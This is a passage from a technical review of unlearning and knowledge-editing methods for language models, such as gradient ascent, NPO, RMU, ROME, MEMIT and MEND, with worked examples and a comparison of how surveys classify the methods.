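*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tests for the same problem. It extracts related facts from the model, along with the model's confidence in each, and uses a second language model to judge whether the forgotten fact still follows from them. The confidence scores matter because the model may have been unsure of the fact before unlearning, in which case a wrong answer afterward is weak evidence that the unlearning worked.

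Entanglement also affects how much damage unlearning does. Qiu and colleagues report a finding by Baluta and colleagues that models unlearn data faster when it resembles the rest of their training data, but their general performance then suffers severely. Unusual data takes longer to unlearn, but the results are better. Knowledge about a dangerous pathogen is likely to resemble a great deal of ordinary biology.

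Concepts and capabilities often have no settled boundary. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a few examples do not determine which behaviour they represent. Ten questions about one pathogen could represent that pathogen, all pathogens, virology or a laboratory technique. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) contrasts targets that someone can list item by item, such as particular clinical records, with broad domains such as biosecurity, which nobody can list in full. It finds that earlier work on domains left the scope implicit.

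*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) proposes that every unlearning target should specify both its scope and the response the developer wants afterwards, such as a refusal with an explanation. This would make results easier to compare, but someone still has to decide where the scope ends, which Yoon and colleagues treat as a policy decision. For bomb-making, a developer might block only step-by-step instructions or also the broadly relevant chemistry, and examining the model can't show which choice is right.

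### Targets outside the weights

Besides its weights, a chatbot may draw on documents it searches, stored answers or notes from earlier conversations. Zhang and colleagues already included stored chats in their account of personal data, and Liu and colleagues noted that Harry Potter text could reach a user through search results. Xu and colleagues make these sources a main subject of their survey and point out that some of the information in them may never have entered training, so no change to the weights could remove it.

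They call it "split forgetting" when the target is removed from one place but survives in another. For example, an assistant might copy a user's old address from a record into a profile summary and then into a stored answer, so deleting the record would leave two copies. In the pathogen case, a model that had completely lost the finding could still retrieve the paper with a search tool.

Xu and colleagues describe an experiment with SBU, a method that changes both the weights and the memory of a medical question-answering system. After the researchers deleted the target entries from the memory, searches found none of them. But in a test with 100 items to forget, the system answered 73% of the questions about those items correctly.

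In another experiment in their survey, the researchers planted artificial secrets in 50 conversation histories and then deleted the original entries. When the assistant had also stored summaries of key facts, the researchers could still extract some secrets word for word. The leakage score was 0.20 with Gemma 3 12B and 0.22 with GPT-4o-mini. Rewriting the summaries after deletion roughly halved these scores, and purging every stored copy reduced them to zero. The researchers did not test whether later conversations or updates could bring the secrets back.

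## How reviews classify the methods for unlearning in language models

Once a developer has chosen a target and collected a forget set, the next decision is how to change the model. Most methods fine-tune it to lower a sum of forgetting and retention terms, like the one that Xu and colleagues give. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use a simpler version without the penalty for moving the weights:

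L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Li, Geng and colleagues put a minus sign before the forget term because they define it as the model's ordinary error on the forget set, which unlearning should raise.

The methods differ mainly in their forget term and in which weights they change. A few don't use the formula and instead either do arithmetic on the weights or change only the prompt or the output.

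### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Ordinary training computes the gradient ∇L, a list of slopes with one entry per weight, and takes a small step downhill, θ ← θ − η∇L, where η is the step size. Gradient ascent reverses the sign:

θ ← θ + η∇L

Each step now makes the forget set less probable. The method takes little compute and needs only the model and the forget set. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues, 2024) reports that Jang and colleagues substantially damaged their models when they unlearned many texts at once. Unlearning the texts one after another reduced the damage.

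Some of the damage occurs because a forget set consists largely of ordinary language. *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two incomplete sentences about Harry Potter. Completing the first requires knowing the names of his two best friends, but the second, in which he walks up to someone and says "Hello. My name is", requires only an understanding of English. Gradient ascent makes both answers less likely, so the model loses language skills along with the facts. A variant called SeUL applies gradient ascent only to the sensitive words in each text, but Blanco-Justicia and colleagues warn that the tools for picking out those words may be imprecise.

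Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. Yao and colleagues instead used a retain term that compares the new model's predictions with the original model's:

L_retain = D_KL(p_old ‖ p_new)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Ordinary training on the retain set teaches the model to predict the actual text, whereas this term teaches it to keep its earlier predictions. Yao and colleagues found that preserving normal performance was harder than unlearning, and that the format of the normal examples made a large difference.

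Gradient ascent has no stopping point, even with a retain term, because the loss on the forget set, −log p, rises without limit as p approaches zero.

### Why negative preference optimization damages models more slowly

Negative preference optimization (NPO) comes from a method for teaching models which answers people prefer. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a developer fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Maini and colleagues adapted DPO to unlearning by treating a refusal as the preferred answer and the original answer as the rejected one. NPO keeps only the rejected answer. Its loss, which Li, Geng and colleagues write in an equivalent form, is the average over the forget set of

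(2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where r = p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)

The ratio r compares the probability of the whole answer now with its probability before unlearning, so it starts at 1. The setting β controls how quickly the method eases off. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient ascent update multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Take a phone number of ten tokens, and suppose the model at first gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. A model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the slope of log p with respect to its score is 1 − p. In ordinary training this slope shrinks as p approaches 1, so the updates fade once the model has learned the text. In gradient ascent the slope grows as the number becomes less likely. NPO multiplies the same slope by its factor. With β = 0.1, the push on each token's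 score changes as follows:

| Probability of each token | r for the whole number | Push in gradient ascent | NPO factor | Push in NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | about 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 0.09 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.009 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

By the third row, the probability of the full number has fallen from about 0.35 to less than one in ten billion. Further steps do almost nothing for the woman who asked for its removal, but they still change weights that the model uses for other text. At this point, gradient ascent's updates are nine times as strong as at the start, while NPO's are less than twice as strong and shrink almost to zero by the last row.

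"Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning" proves, under simplifying assumptions, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. Collapse is still possible because the factor by which NPO scales gradient ascent's updates never quite reaches zero. As β approaches zero, this factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

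The factor also depends on the length of the answer. If each token in a 100-token passage becomes only a fifth less likely, r falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the factor falls to 0.19. NPO's effect may therefore weaken on a long passage while the model can still produce much of it. Qiu and colleagues describe a successor, SimNPO, which adjusts for length.

Experiments partly support the theory. TOFU, a common benchmark, tests whether a model can forget some of 200 invented authors after learning about them all. Xu and colleagues report that on TOFU, versions of NPO balanced forgetting and usefulness better than methods based on gradient ascent. Increasing the weight of the retain term at first improved both, but beyond a certain point it reduced forgetting. Lizzo and Heck, who wrote *Unlearning in LLMs*, compared methods with forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of the TOFU facts. NPO passed their test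 of forgetting at all three sizes, but the model's other abilities declined sharply as the forget set grew. Gradient ascent and gradient difference failed the test at every size. UNLEARN, Lizzo and Heck's own method, performed best.

### Refusals and replacement answers

Gradient ascent and NPO make an old answer less likely without specifying a new one. Developers can instead fine-tune the model on a new answer, such as a refusal, random text or a substitute, using the ordinary loss:

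L_forget = −log p(y_new | x)

This loss has a minimum of zero, which the model reaches when it always gives the new answer. The updates therefore get smaller as training succeeds, as they do in ordinary learning.

Eldan and Russinovich used substitutes to remove Harry Potter from Llama 2 7B. They first trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it favoured Harry Potter terms even more strongly. They then compared the copy's scores with the original's and calculated what a model unfamiliar with the books might predict:

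s_generic = s_original − α · max(0, s_copy − s_original)

If the original model gives "Ron" a score of 8 as one of Harry's friends and the copy gives it 11, then with α = 2 the generic score is 8 − 2 × (11 − 8) = 2. Names whose scores did not rise keep their original scores and can now rank above "Ron". Eldan and Russinovich also had GPT-4 replace distinctive expressions with generic ones, and fine-tuned the original model on the resulting predictions.

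The fine-tuning took about an hour on a single graphics processor and barely changed the model's results on standard benchmarks. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues doubt that the method would work as well on non-fiction, because it has few invented terms to replace and its content is mostly ideas.

Other methods teach refusal through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives a score for each. RULE, for example, rewards the model for refusing questions about the target, and includes difficult questions near the boundary so that the model learns which ones to refuse. Qiu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning generalizes to unfamiliar questions better than fine-tuning on fixed answers, but it is slower and less stable.

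Results also depend on how the developer writes the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) observes that refusal training usually uses question-and-answer pairs, while methods that lower the probability of a text use continuous prose. Both often fail when a user asks for the same knowledge in another form. Even methods that otherwise generalized well had trouble when the answer contained tokens absent from the unlearning examples. This fits the finding by Elhelo and colleagues that a model's recall of a fact can depend on the format of the question.

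### Representation misdirection

The methods above calculate their loss from the model's output. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which its developers introduced together with the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge, works on activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The developer picks a layer and a random direction u, which stays fixed, and trains the model on two terms:

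L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖h_new − c · u‖²

L_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

Here h_old and h_new are the activations for a token in the chosen layer before and after the update, c is a scaling number, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two sets of activations.

In a layer with only two activations per token, for example, a word in a text about pathogens might originally produce (3, 4), while c · u is (6, −8). The squared distance is (3 − 6)² + (4 + 8)² = 153, and training reduces it by moving the word's activations towards (6, −8). Other words in hazardous texts move towards the same point, so the later layers receive nearly the same meaningless signal for all of them. For harmless text, the retain term keeps the activations close to their original values.

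RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it, and its developers found a suitable layer by trial. In the model Zephyr-7B, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP and largely preserved accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Xu and colleagues stress that the retain term protects only the kinds of harmless text that the developer included.

Later work changed the target that activations are moved towards. Dang and colleagues found that a fixed coefficient c works poorly in deeper layers, so they scaled it to the size of the original activations. LUNAR moves activations towards those that occur when the model refuses, so users get an intelligible answer.

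Other methods first search for the parts of the model that hold the information to be removed. DEPN finds neurons associated with private details such as phone numbers and sets their activations to zero. It needs no fine-tuning, but the model becomes much less useful as the forget set grows, because more neurons are switched off. PISCES breaks a layer's activity into simpler features and edits those that correspond to the target concept. In its developers' experiments, it affected other knowledge less than competing methods did, and the removed knowledge was harder to relearn. Xu and colleagues point out that PISCES can miss features, and that its reported efficiency doesn't account for training the tool that finds them. Rank-one editing, which comes from research on model editing, also changes weights at a chosen location.

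### Subtracting a task vector

To make a model less toxic with this method, a developer first makes a copy more toxic. The developer fine-tunes the copy on toxic text, and the difference between the copy's weights and the original's is the task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

The developer then subtracts it from the original model:

θ_new = θ_original − τ

If fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.58, its entry in the task vector is 0.08, and subtracting that from the original weight gives 0.42. The subtraction is trivial, so nearly all the effort goes into the fine-tuning.

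The method assumes that moving the weights in the opposite direction from learning produces forgetting, which is why Si and colleagues compare one version of it to gradient ascent. *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* calls the effectiveness of such arithmetic debatable and asks for more theoretical analysis. According to Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, the method suits broad behaviour such as toxicity but cannot remove a single fact or a particular passage, so it would not help the woman with the phone number.

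Developers can reduce the computing resources needed by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights W, trains two small matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W. A model trained on toxic text this way has weights W + BA, and subtracting BA instead gives W − BA. Another method, Ethos, separates the task vector into general and undesired parts and subtracts only the undesired parts.

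### Changing only the prompt or the output

A company that uses another company's model usually can't access the weights, but it can still control the model's inputs and outputs.

In-context unlearning places misleading examples in the prompt. Suppose a model that sorts film reviews must behave as if it had never seen a certain positive review. The developer puts that review in the prompt with the label "negative", adds several other reviews with correct labels, and ends with the user's question. The false label is meant to cancel what the model learned from the review, and the correct ones limit the side effects. In tests on three classification datasets, the technique sometimes did better than methods that change the weights. Labels are easy to reverse in classification, but the equivalent for an open-ended question is less clear.

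Developers can also add an instruction to refuse, or filter the answers before users see them. More elaborate methods adjust the scores of possible next tokens. One of these, δ-Unlearning, uses two small models, only one of which has undergone unlearning, and adds the difference between their scores to the large model's scores. If a forbidden name scores 2 in the small model that has undergone unlearning and 7 in the other, the difference is −5, and a score of 9 in the large model becomes 4.

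Blanco-Justicia and colleagues conclude that methods that rely on a prompt, a filter or a score adjustment provide no real privacy under the right to be forgotten, because the model still holds the information. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without these additions.

### How the surveys sort the methods

Surveys classify unlearning methods by different criteria, so the same method can have a different label in each. The table uses RMU as an example. Three of the surveys came out too early or are too general to classify RMU clearly, so the table labels it using each survey's own definitions.

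| Survey | Sorts methods by | Coverage | Place of RMU | What the scheme hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | How the change is made: optimizing weights, merging weights or prompting | Nine methods from 2022 and 2023 | Would fall under optimizing weights | Gradient ascent, added layers and switched-off neurons share a class |
| Blanco-Justicia and colleagues | Where the change is made: all weights, some weights, added parts, or input and output | About 20 methods up to early 2024 | Would fall under changes to some weights | Exact retraining and gradient ascent share a class |
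| Li, Geng and colleagues | Main technique: direct fine-tuning, localized changes, helper models, or input and output | Ten families of methods, including some for models that handle images | Localized changes | RMU is also a form of fine-tuning |
| Qiu and colleagues | Stage: during training, after training or during use | More than 180 papers since 2021 | After training, under both its loss and its choice of weights | Removable add-ons appear beside changes to the original weights |
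| *Unlearning in LLMs* | Point of intervention: data, architecture, weights, a mixture or other | Language models, including those that several parties train together | Could fall under data or weights | Gradient ascent counts as a data method although it changes the weights |
| Xu and colleagues | What is changed: prompt, output loss, activations or selected weights | Work up to August 2026, including AI agents | Editing of activations and weights | RMU shares a class with PISCES, which edits selected features |

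Li, Geng and colleagues classify RMU under localized changes. Qiu and colleagues object because that label combines the choice of loss with the separate choice of which weights to update. RMU's loss depends on activations, and RMU updates the weights of three layers. A developer could apply NPO to the same three layers, or use RMU's loss on different ones.

Xu and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why it helps to separate these decisions. It combined ReGLU, a method for setting up and constraining LoRA updates, with an existing gradient difference loss. On Zephyr-7B, this reduced average accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions to 35.1%, compared with 38.1% for VILA, a rival LoRA method. The models kept at least 95% of their original MMLU score. A survey that sorts methods only by their loss would not show what caused this difference in accuracy.

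Some surveys classify methods in ways that do not fit their own definitions. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues define a local method as one that changes only a subset of the weights, and they classify task vectors as local. But fine-tuning can change every weight, and subtracting the resulting task vector then changes every weight too. They also say that methods affecting all the weights offer a stronger guarantee of unlearning. That is true of SISA, which retrains without the deleted data, but gradient ascent is in the same class and offers no such guarantee.

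*Unlearning in LLMs* classifies gradient ascent and NPO as data-centric because they alter the training signal. It classifies direct fine-tuning as parameter-centric, including fine-tuning on Eldan and Russinovich's replacement answers. All of these methods fine-tune the model's weights on selected text, so a reader who looks only at the parameter-centric class would miss gradient ascent and NPO, two of the most common ways to change the weights.

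Sorting methods by stage can obscure whether they are reversible. Qiu and colleagues put EUL among the methods used after training, alongside gradient ascent and RMU. EUL inserts a new layer and trains it to forget, leaving the original weights unchanged. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that switching off such an addition can bring the unlearned content back, but the category's name doesn't indicate this.

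*Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) organizes methods around four practical difficulties: lost performance, incomplete unlearning, cost and lack of access to the weights. This helps readers who face one of these problems, but it separates methods that work in similar ways. Ren and colleagues sort methods by the designers' intent, which none of the other schemes uses as its main axis.

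Surveys also grade the same methods differently. Li, Geng and colleagues rate replacement answers and task vectors "low" for preserving a model's usefulness, while Blanco-Justicia and colleagues rate both medium to high. Li, Geng and colleagues also rate gradient ascent "high" for robust forgetting, although it failed Lizzo and Heck's test at every size. The grades summarize experiments with different models, targets and tests, so they are a poor basis for choosing a method.

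### Which survey suits which reader

The survey by Si and colleagues is the easiest introduction. It is short and explains each of its nine methods separately, but it predates NPO and RMU.

The survey by Li, Geng and colleagues gives more formulas for readers who want to implement a method, but its details need checking. It wrongly states that gradient ascent minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which it maximizes, and it labels the formula for NPO as DPO.

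Qiu and colleagues' survey is more useful to a developer comparing many options, because it covers the most papers and treats the loss and the choice of weights separately. For companies without access to the weights, its chapter on methods used while a model is running is also suitable, as is the part of Tu and colleagues' survey on unlearning without that access.

The survey by Xu and colleagues is the most useful one for assistants that search documents or keep memories. They compared it with six earlier surveys of language model unlearning, including one by Le-Khac and Truong (2025), and found that the earlier surveys gave less coverage to coordinating changes in the model with deletions from search indexes, caches and agents' memories.

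An auditor might start with the review by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, because knowing where a change was made helps the auditor decide what to inspect. If a company added a layer, the auditor can remove it and test the model again. If the company changed only the prompt, the auditor can run the model without it. The auditor has no such simple check for a change spread over all the weights.

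## What counts as an edit, and how editing reviews classify the methods

When a developer edits a model to name a country's new prime minister, the difficulty is deciding how far the change should reach. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, call the prompts that an edit should affect its scope. If f is the original model, the edited model f′ should satisfy

f′(x) = the new answer if x is in scope, and f(x) if it is not

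This formula requires the answer to change for every wording of the edited fact and unrelated answers to stay the same. It doesn't cover other facts that change as a consequence of the edit, because each of those needs its own new answer. For example, if the new prime minister belongs to a different party, the answer to "Which party leads the government?" must change to the name of that party.

Yao and colleagues therefore tested separately whether edited models also answered correctly about facts that follow from an edit. One edit changed a model's answer about which university Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The model then had to answer that he lived in Ann Arbor as a student, not Dublin. With GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the best of seven methods answered only 55% of such questions correctly. *UniEdit* (2025), a benchmark that covers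 many subject areas, also found that editing methods had trouble with complex cases of this kind, especially methods that locate a fact before changing it.

Some questions have several correct answers, which makes it harder to say what an edit should leave unchanged. If a novelist publishes another book, the model should learn the new title without losing the earlier ones. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes such cases in its tests of side effects.

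### How ROME writes a fact into the weights

The best-known editing method is rank-one model editing (ROME), by Meng and colleagues. It belongs to the locate-then-edit family, whose methods search for the part of the network that supplies a fact and then change the weights there.

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block with two weight matrices. ROME treats the second matrix, W, as a memory. The first matrix produces a list of numbers called a key, which reflects what the text is about. W turns the key into another list, called a value, which adds information for later layers to use. If the text were "the prime minister of" followed by a country, the value would help the model produce a name.

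Meng and colleagues choose a layer by causal tracing. They corrupt the subject's activations so that the model loses the answer, then restore the activations at one point in the network at a time to see where the answer returns. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* that this method pointed to feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

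ROME then needs a key and a value for the edit. As Wang and colleagues describe, it obtains the key k by averaging the subject's keys over several prompts. It finds the value v by searching for numbers that make the later layers give the new answer. The new matrix W′ must turn k into v exactly and otherwise disturb the existing memory as little as possible. With the existing keys as the columns of a matrix K and their values as the columns of V, the task is to

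minimize ‖W′K − V‖², subject to W′k = v

The solution takes four steps:

1. The original W is assumed to be the best fit to the existing pairs, so it satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Writing C for KKᵀ gives WC = VKᵀ.
2. A Lagrange multiplier Λ, which is a column of numbers, brings in the condition W′k = v. Setting the derivative to zero, with constant factors absorbed into Λ, gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ = WC + Λkᵀ.
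3. Multiplying both sides on the right by C⁻¹ gives W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. (C is symmetric, so kᵀC⁻¹ is the same as (C⁻¹k)ᵀ.)
4. Putting this into W′k = v gives Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The change to W is a rank-one matrix, which is a column multiplied by a row. The column contains the correction, and the row determines how much of it each key receives.

A layer with only two numbers per key shows the effect. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key initially produces itself as its value, and let the edit require k = (1, 0) to produce v = (0, 1). Then v − Wk = (−1, 1), the denominator is 1, and

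W′ = [1 0; 0 1] + [−1 0; 1 0] = [0 0; 1 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows.

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), a related key | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit also unintentionally changes the related key, which receives 80% of the correction because it overlaps with the edited key. In the prime minister example, the related key might belong to the same country's president or to a neighbouring country.

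C reduces this damage by directing the change away from keys that the layer uses often. Suppose C is diagonal with entries 1 and 9, so the layer uses the second direction much more than the first. An edit to the key (1, 1) then applies 90% of the correction to the rarely used key (1, 0) and 10% to the common key (0, 1). If C were the identity matrix, each would receive half.

The formula fails if C has no inverse. Yao and colleagues found this problem in OPT-13B, where ROME succeeded in only 22% of edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions, compared with 99% in the larger GPT-NeoX-20B.

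ROME changes one fact at a time. MEMIT, by the same research group, changes many together by minimizing the total error over old and new pairs:

Σ_old ‖W′kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ_new ‖W′kⱼ − vⱼ‖²

MEMIT does not treat the new facts as strict conditions, so it can allow a small error in one of them to reduce damage elsewhere. It also spreads the change over several layers.

### Editors that learn how to edit

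MEND belongs to a family that trains a second, smaller network to do the editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact would produce a gradient, and MEND passes this gradient through the small network H, which returns a more precise change:

θ′ = θ + H(∇L)

H learns from many example edits. Its training loss has one term for giving the new answer, including to reworded questions, and another for keeping unrelated predictions the same. The gradient from a single token is a column multiplied by a row, so H only has to process those two lists of numbers. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, that means 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

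Yao and colleagues timed ten edits to GPT-J. MEND took about half a second and ROME took two to three minutes. But MEND first needed more than seven hours of training, and computing the statistics for ROME's matrix C can take hours or days. A developer therefore benefits from MEND's speed only if they can reuse the trained editor for many edits.

### Edits outside the original weights

SERAC stores edits in an external memory and leaves the original model unchanged. A classifier compares each question with the stored edits. If one applies, a second model answers using that edit; otherwise, the original model answers. When Yao and colleagues tested SERAC on GPT-J, it left 99% or more of unrelated answers unchanged but correctly answered fewer than 20% of the questions about consequences and alternative names. Zhang and colleagues also found SERAC's text less fluent on several tasks, because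 the second model is usually smaller than the original.

GRACE works inside the network, using a codebook of activations from one layer, each paired with a replacement that leads to the desired answer. When a new prompt produces activations close enough to a stored entry, GRACE uses the replacement. Otherwise, it leaves the activations unchanged. T-Patcher adds a new neuron to the last layer for each mistake. Training these neurons is slow, and ten edits took about half an hour.

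Some methods edit through the prompt, without adding a new network. IKE puts the new fact before the user's question, together with examples of when to repeat it, when to apply it to a related question and when to ignore it. MeLLo splits questions that involve several facts into steps. To find the prime minister's children, it first prompts the model for the prime minister's name, checks the answer against its stored edits, and then prompts the model about that person's children.

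In experiments by Yao and colleagues, IKE, which adds text to the prompt, was the best method for getting a model to use edited facts. GPT-J answered 93% of reversed questions correctly with IKE, 46% with ROME and none with MEND. A model can apparently reason better with a fact in its prompt than with one edited into its weights. However, the added text also changed about 40% of unrelated answers on ZsRE.

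### What repeated edits do to a model

Most tests of editing make one change, measure the result and undo it before making the next. A success rate of 99% therefore describes a model with a single edit, but a developer who updates a model every week adds new edits to the earlier ones.

The two-number example shows what can go wrong. The edit moved the related key (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4), so the developer might use ROME again to restore its old value. With C still set to the identity matrix, the second edit gives

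W″ = [0.64 0.48; 0.36 0.52]

The related key is now correct, but most of the first edit is lost. The key (1, 0) produces (0.64, 0.36) when it should produce (0, 1). The unrelated key (0, 1), whose output the first edit did not change, now produces (0.48, 0.52). Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they have much more room, but each edit can still disturb earlier edits whose keys overlap with its own.

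In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, ROME performed well for 10 successive edits but had deteriorated by 100. MEMIT declined less sharply after 100, while MEND was already much worse at 10. SERAC and T-Patcher, which do not change the original weights, were generally stable.

Zhang and colleagues measured wider damage in Llama 2 7B. Five edits with ROME lowered the model's score on the quiz questions in TriviaQA from 45.4 to 45.2, while fine-tuning a single layer lowered it to 34.6. They also tested sequences of up to 1,000 edits with ROME, the fine-tuning method and AdaLoRA, which trains small added matrices. All three deteriorated sharply on every measure by 1,000 edits, although AdaLoRA was fairly stable for about the first 100.

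*Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) went further, applying 8,000 edits in 400 batches of 20. Models edited with ROME, MEND or MEMIT then gave the new answer less than half the time, whether the question used the original wording or a paraphrase. The paper introduces a competing method, RLEdit, but this result agrees with the earlier experiments.

Editors deteriorate partly because edits change the model they were designed to work on. MEND's small network learned to correct the original weights, and its corrections fit less well as those weights change. Methods also tend to write different facts to the same layers, which Zhang and colleagues give as the fifth for ROME and the last three for MEND. AlphaEdit, a newer method, tries to limit the damage by restricting each change to directions that the keys of protected facts do not use.

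Mazzia and colleagues reproduce results from tests that make many edits at once. MEMIT still worked well with large batches, while ROME and MEND lost almost all their success before reaching 1,000 edits. Yao and colleagues found that MEMIT's new answers remained reliable after 1,000 simultaneous edits, though it changed more unrelated answers. The MEMIT results are somewhat reassuring for a developer who collects changes and applies them together, but they don't show that the model will keep working after 1,000 updates made one after another.

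### Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that an edit's success was unrelated to where causal tracing had located the fact. This challenges the idea that locate-then-edit methods depend on finding where a model stores a fact. Mazzia and colleagues conclude from the paper that such methods are surprisingly unreliable guides to which weights to change.

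Zhang and colleagues add evidence that causal tracing may not find individual facts. They traced three facts about the Japanese pop group SMAP: the country where it was formed, the language of that country, and what type of group it is. The first two are closely connected and the third is not, yet tracing identified roughly the same layers for all three. It seemed to find the area associated with SMAP rather than the particular fact.

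ROME can reasonably be defended as a practical tool, because an editor only needs a place where a change works. The fact may have been stored somewhere else, but the developer has what they wanted if the model now names the new prime minister and its other answers are intact. Another result from Zhang and colleagues fits this defence. They compared two ways of fine-tuning the layer that causal tracing had picked for ROME. On a set of counterfactual edits, one succeeded 45% of the time and the other 100%. Both changed the same layer, so the difference came from the training objective.

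The reply does not help anyone who wants to use editing to remove facts. If editing a layer that did not hold the fact can change the answer, a successful edit is little evidence of what remains elsewhere in the model. Hochman and colleagues found second routes to the same answer, which makes this concern more concrete.

### Which consequences should follow from an edit

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that researchers have not defined what a correct edit would be. Changing a fact in a model resembles revising a belief, and philosophers have long disagreed about how a rational person should do that. A new belief can conflict with many old ones, and logic alone rarely determines which of them to give up.

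Even in the fairly easy case of the prime minister, the edit instruction (s, r, o → o*) leaves out how the change happened, which affects what else the model should update. If the new prime minister won an election, the model should probably expect a different governing party and cabinet, but if the old one resigned and a colleague took over, the party stays the same.

Tests that use false facts make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues describe BIRD, a method that tries to make edits work in both directions. If someone edits a model so that it gives London as the capital of France, BIRD's developers want the model to complete "London is the capital of" with "France" rather than "England". But no fact about the world determines which answer is right, because the edit could mean that London is now in France, that France has moved its government abroad, or that England and France share a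 capital.

Benchmark designers can respond by testing only clear consequences. Yao and colleagues limited their reversed questions to suitable relations, such as those that pair one subject with one object, and had people check the facts used in their questions about consequences. This makes the scores meaningful, but it excludes consequences that are only probable, which are common in ordinary life. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues instead built a partly artificial dataset whose right answers come from an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which updates every probability by the rules of probability theory. That gives an exact standard within the dataset, but developers have no such reasoner to consult when they edit a real fact, such as who is prime minister.

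The objection therefore applies more to claims that a method edits "knowledge" in general than to a simple update with a few agreed consequences. It also means that a method can score low on consequences because the expected answers are disputed or because the method is weak.

### How the reviews sort the methods and treat erasing

Four large editing reviews cover many of the same methods but group them differently:

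| Review | Sorts methods by | ROME and MEMIT | MEND | SERAC and GRACE | View of erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Whether the original weights change | Weights change, by locating first | Weights change, through a trained editor | Weights stay, with a memory (SERAC) or added parameters (GRACE) | Editing includes unlearning, but erasing is left for later work |
| Mazzia and colleagues | Technique | Direct editing | Meta-learning | Changes to the architecture | Unlearning is a complementary task |
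| Wang and colleagues | Where and how new knowledge enters | Local modification | Global optimization | External memorization | Unlearning is unsuitable for editing |
| Zhang and colleagues | An analogy with human learning | Mastery | Mastery | Recognition (SERAC) or association (GRACE) | Erasure is one of three kinds of edit |

The scheme by Yao and colleagues is the most useful for safety questions because it shows whether the old weights are still in place. They count methods that add parameters as leaving the model's weights unchanged, but *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) lists such methods among those that modify parameters.

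The survey by Mazzia and colleagues has no category for methods that edit through the prompt. It is most helpful to a developer who plans many updates, because it records whether each method accepts single edits, batches or sequences. Its performance figures need checking against the source. It lists a 45.6% success rate for MEND with GPT-J on ZsRE and credits the results to Yao and colleagues, whose own table lists 98.15%.

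Wang and colleagues explain the mathematics in the most detail, but their label "global optimization" is misleading for MEND. They define global optimization as updating all the weights, and according to Zhang and colleagues, MEND edits only the last three layers.

Zhang and colleagues' analogy is easy to remember but can mislead, because "mastery" sounds like the deepest form of learning. On their counterfactual edits, ROME, a "mastery" method, correctly answered 56% of the questions about an edit's consequences, while SERAC, a "recognition" method, correctly answered 76%.

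More recent surveys add other ways to sort the field. Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs*, argue that earlier surveys concentrated on how an edit works and often overlooked the function of the edited knowledge. They classify methods by both. Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi, in *Editing Across Languages*, review whether an edit made in one language carries over to others, and identify such transfer as a persistent difficulty. If an edit in English updates who is prime minister, for example, the model may still give the old name in Hindi.

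The four reviews also disagree about whether erasing knowledge counts as editing, and their positions are not always consistent. Wang and colleagues call unlearning unsuitable for editing, but they include F-Learning, which subtracts old knowledge from the weights before adding new knowledge. They also cover DEPN, which surveys of unlearning classify as an unlearning method. The *KnowledgeSmith* framework treats editing and unlearning as versions of a single optimization problem. This helps researchers compare methods, but it doesn't mean both tasks should be judged by the same standard.

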